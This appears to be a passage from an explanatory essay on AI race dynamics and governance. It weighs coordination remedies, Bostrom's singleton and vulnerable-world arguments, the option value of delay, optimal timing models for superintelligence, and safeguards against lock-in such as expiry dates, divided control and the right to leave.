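| Prize-sharing | Works if the share is large and the winner has to pay | Reduces the fear of coming second | Helps if it keeps slower competitors in business |
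| One party's restraint | Fails, because rivals still gain by racing | Can reassure a rival that sees it | Fails, because the careful party loses its place |
| Common rule on speed | Works with enforcement | Works, perhaps with little enforcement | Works if it also binds newcomers |
| Audits without a speed limit | Improve safety but leave the incentive to race | Can build trust if rivals see the results | Do little to protect careful competitors |
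| Immediate publication of all findings | Works in theory, but delays and secrets bring the race back | Works in theory, with the same weakness | Removes leads but makes it easier for newcomers to join |
| Single project | Ends the race among its members | Ends the race among its members | Works only if it can prevent new rivals |
| Verification or embedded evaluators | Need penalties as well | May be enough | Need penalties as well |
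| Conditional promises | Work if someone can enforce them once they take effect | Work if the parties can see who has joined | Fail if outsiders can outgrow the members |
| Treaty between states | Needs inspections and penalties | Needs inspections | Needs to cover every state that could host a project |
| Threat of sabotage | Works if detection is likely and the threat is believable | May destroy the trust that restraint depends on | Becomes impractical with too many projects to watch |

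## Can a remedy close off the future as well?

Enforced treaties, shared speed limits and merged projects all need an actor strong enough to hold back every competitor. An actor that strong may also be able to stop anyone from correcting its mistakes. Ending a race can therefore preserve humanity's options but leave very few people able to use them.

### The case for a single authority

The most powerful body of this kind would be a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also do very little, perhaps guaranteeing security while people pursue their own aims.

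Any singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems. It could forbid arms races, stop colonists from wasting the resources of space in a rush for the frontier, and keep competition from eroding what people value. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have already grown from small bands into states and international organisations.

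Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), adds an argument based on the black balls described earlier, the inventions that would destroy a civilisation by default. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

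- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

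The powers needed to prevent disaster would depend on the invention. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, prevention might require surveillance of everybody. If a new weapon instead made it safe for states to strike first, watching citizens would help little, and the world would need an authority over governments. Bostrom's real-world example of a case that could resemble the second is a race to build superintelligence.

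He also argues that it may be too late to build these powers once the danger is obvious. Governments can take decades to agree and a surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous recipe could spread online within days. One answer is to build the system early and keep it on standby. This is like buying an option, since the world pays now to be able to act later. But whoever controls the system decides when to use it, and could turn it against the public, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

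Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not conclude that the world should build such powers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance. The record so far is weak evidence for either side, because we can infer little about new kinds of technology from having survived many earlier inventions.

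### What the world loses without rivals

When one state adopts a ruinous policy today, other states limit the damage. Its people may emigrate, its reformers can point to better-run countries, and its rivals may overtake it or intervene. Bostrom points out that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton. He adds that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials who might turn against them, and AI could remove that weakness.

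Suppose each of many states has a 10% chance per century of becoming a tyranny, and each tyranny has a 50% chance per century of ending. In the long run, about one state in six is a tyranny at any time. Now suppose a singleton has only a 1% chance per century of becoming a tyranny, but its tyranny never ends. The chance that it has become one is about 10% after a thousand years and 63% after ten thousand. Given enough time, a singleton can therefore be more likely than a state to be a tyranny, even if it is only a tenth as likely to become one in any given century.

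Competition can end in permanent disaster too. If rivalry between states carries a 5% chance of extinction per century, humanity has a 40% chance of dying out within a thousand years. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction should then prefer the singleton. If the extinction risk is only 0.5% per century, they should prefer rivalry, unless they give great weight to the temporary tyrannies along the way. The choice depends mainly on which permanent disaster is more likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

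A singleton could also lock in an honest mistake. Suppose ten states each try a different policy, and each policy has an independent 20% chance of being a great improvement. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and the other states can then copy it. An authority that imposes one policy everywhere has only a 20% chance. It could run the ten trials itself, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. But nobody outside it could make it accept a result that threatened its own position.

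Creating a singleton may also be dangerous. If states expect one of them to end up controlling everything, second place is worth very little. Most of the race models predict that states will then take greater risks to win. An authority that states form by agreement would avoid this problem, but they would have to trust one another enough to create it.

### Who will use the options that people preserve?

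In the opening example, going ahead after the wait brings either a gain of 90 (probability 0.6) or a loss of 100 (probability 0.4). Waiting is worth 54 only if whoever decides then will choose well. The table shows what happens if they do not:

| Who decides later | What they do | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| People who respond to the evidence | Go ahead only if the project is good | 54 |
| People indifferent to the evidence | Always go ahead | 14 |
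| People who gain from others' losses | Go ahead only if the project is bad | −40 |

Acting now is worth 20, and permanently ruling out the project is worth 0. If the later deciders will always go ahead, delay is worse than acting now, because they will run the same risk for a smaller gain. If they gain from others' losses, delay is even worse than permanently ruling out the project.

Often nobody knows who will decide later. If the people deciding later will be either responsible or indifferent, waiting is better than acting now when the chance that they are responsible is above 15%. If they will be either responsible or people who gain from others' losses, that chance must be above 64%. Below 43%, waiting has negative value, and it might be best to use today's power to remove the option so that nobody can misuse it.

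This objection is especially strong against the argument that humanity should survive so that its descendants can decide what to do with the future. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* grants that descendants could, in principle, end a future that had gone badly wrong. But it argues that people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to do so, since otherwise the future would not have become so terrible.

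Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. If people could and would always stop a bad future, reducing its value to zero, the option to stop would add 40 to the expected value. If people in a bad future managed this only one time in ten, the option would add 4. How wise people would be in the good futures makes no difference, because they would have nothing to stop.

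Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept this argument. They expect most of the harm in possible futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. They still favour reducing extinction risk, but mainly for other reasons, such as that powerful future agents will probably share some human values. Lukas Gloor, whom the option-value essay quotes, thinks the option still matters "quite a bit", partly because later people will know more and may still have dangers to avert.

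The objection is much weaker against a short pause. If a company delays a model by six months, roughly the same executives, regulators and voters will still be making the decisions when the pause ends. A reflection lasting a thousand years would leave the decision to people whom nobody alive today can assess. A singleton adds to the problem, because one change of leadership could replace every important decision-maker at once.

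Preserving an option therefore takes more than delay. In the last example, the expected value would rise by 16 if people had a one in two chance of stopping a bad future instead of a one in ten chance. Secure elections, a free press and courts that can restrain the authority might raise that chance more than a longer delay would.

### What does waiting cost?

Even if the people who decide later are wise, others suffer and die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how delay affects people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might be able to cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

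In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If launching it succeeds, they have 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

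That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which safety research reduces the risk, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *p* is the risk if people launch now, and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ afterwards (0.07%). The formula gives these delays:

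| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, so a long delay is unnecessary. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

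Under the model, people should accept surprisingly large risks. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by only about two percentage points, and deaths from ordinary causes during that year would cancel the benefit.

Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the same reasoning favours waiting until the risk falls to about 6%, which would take about 20 years instead of nine if the risk started at 50%. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best delay is between nine and 20 years.

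Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whose interests would usually favour a longer wait. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other threats that continue during a delay. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and research again reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year. Humanity then has the best chance of survival if it waits until the risk from AI is about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warns that for people who care only about their own survival, it would be rational to accept even more.

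Critics also object to the way Bostrom counts the interests of people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter says that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that counting only their own life-years ignores these wishes. Bostrom replies that he is examining one moral perspective and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He adds that although concern for children favours delay, concern for elderly parents favours speed.

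Another commenter argues that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. Haste, like a badly designed pause, could therefore lead to stable tyranny. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This requirement would be hard to meet, and it would give the decision mostly to people outside the companies and governments that are racing. But if the majority refused, the sick and elderly, who have the strongest reason to hurry according to Bostrom's analysis, would lose their best chance of a cure.

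A pause can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, a two-year pause will end with 16 times as much available. Developers could then leap suddenly to much more advanced systems, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the ones in between. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on ordinary computers, which no authority could easily control. Limiting chip production as well would reduce this danger but would require a broader and more intrusive agreement.

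Bostrom adds that an early pause may use up people's willingness to pause later. If nothing bad happens, they may decide the warnings were false. A ban with an exception for national security could also move the work into secret military projects.

He would rather move quickly towards AI with general abilities and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can test the actual system, so a few months or years at that stage would achieve more than the same time spent earlier. But competitors tend to become more reckless as they near the end of a race. A developer that hurries to build such a system may find a rival close behind and have no time left for the pause.

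### Can safeguards prevent lock-in without restarting the race?

A safeguard that makes an authority easier to stop can also make it easier to defy. Four common designs differ in how far they have this effect:

| Design | Effect on lock-in | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Ends a mistaken rule unless people renew it | Weakens it as the end approaches |
| Narrow powers | Limit how much of life one mistake can affect | Leave gaps that competitors can exploit |
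| Divided control | Makes abuse harder, but can also make repeal harder | Slows the response to an emergency |
| Right to leave | Keeps alternatives alive | Allows a member to leave and race |

If a ban has an expiry date, its supporters have to make the case for it again when it lapses. This addresses a problem that Bostrom describes in the same paper. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of caution, and their successors may feel the same. Competition would usually prevent such endless delay, but a single authority has no competitors.

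The drawback is that everyone knows when the rule will end. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party restrains itself only because others could punish it later, and that threat weakens as the last day approaches. Parties may also spend the final months preparing to race. In an assurance game, however, restraint can last until the final day.

The form of a pause affects how easily it ends. When a leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends on its own once a rival catches up, which may take only a few months. A government ban can last longer than it should. An international ban is the hardest to end, because nobody outside it can continue development and show that the fears were mistaken. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

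Tying the end of a pause to evidence could be better than fixing a date. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system repeatedly, launching early if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. This approach does better than any fixed delay, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Narrow powers reduce the damage from a bad decision. An agency that can only inspect large data centres and stop training runs cannot decide what people may read or whom they may elect. Bostrom's 2019 argument supports only two such powers: suppressing acts that almost everyone condemns, and resolving conflicts that could devastate civilisation. But a narrow purpose can still require broad powers. To prevent anyone from making a dangerous virus at home, for example, an agency might have to watch everybody's home.

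Divided control means that several independent bodies must approve before the authority can act. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 90% chance of approving a justified emergency measure in time. The results depend on how many must agree:

| Approval needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified measure goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 90% |
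| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to approve a measure reduces both the risk of abuse and the share of justified measures that are blocked. Requiring all three protects better against abuse but blocks over a quarter of justified measures. These figures assume the bodies make their mistakes independently. If one party or company influenced all three, dividing control would achieve little. Bostrom suggests using cryptography so that a surveillance system cannot operate without several parties' permission, though he leaves open how well this would work in practice.

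A veto can also entrench a mistake. If all three bodies must agree before a ban can end, any one of them can keep it in place forever. A design meant to prevent lock-in should therefore require broad agreement to use or renew a power, but much less agreement to end it.

The right to leave is the only one of these designs that directly preserves rivals. A state that leaves can try another policy, and the threat of departures gives the authority a reason to govern well. The right to leave also makes joining less risky, since a state that joins by mistake can get out. But a member of an agreement on AI could use this right to start racing when racing was most advantageous.

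The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the use of such clauses and their limits. It took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but nearly all the other members have stayed. A longer notice period, with inspections throughout, would give the remaining members more time to respond. With AI, a country could gain a substantial lead within three months, possibly before the others could negotiate a new agreement.
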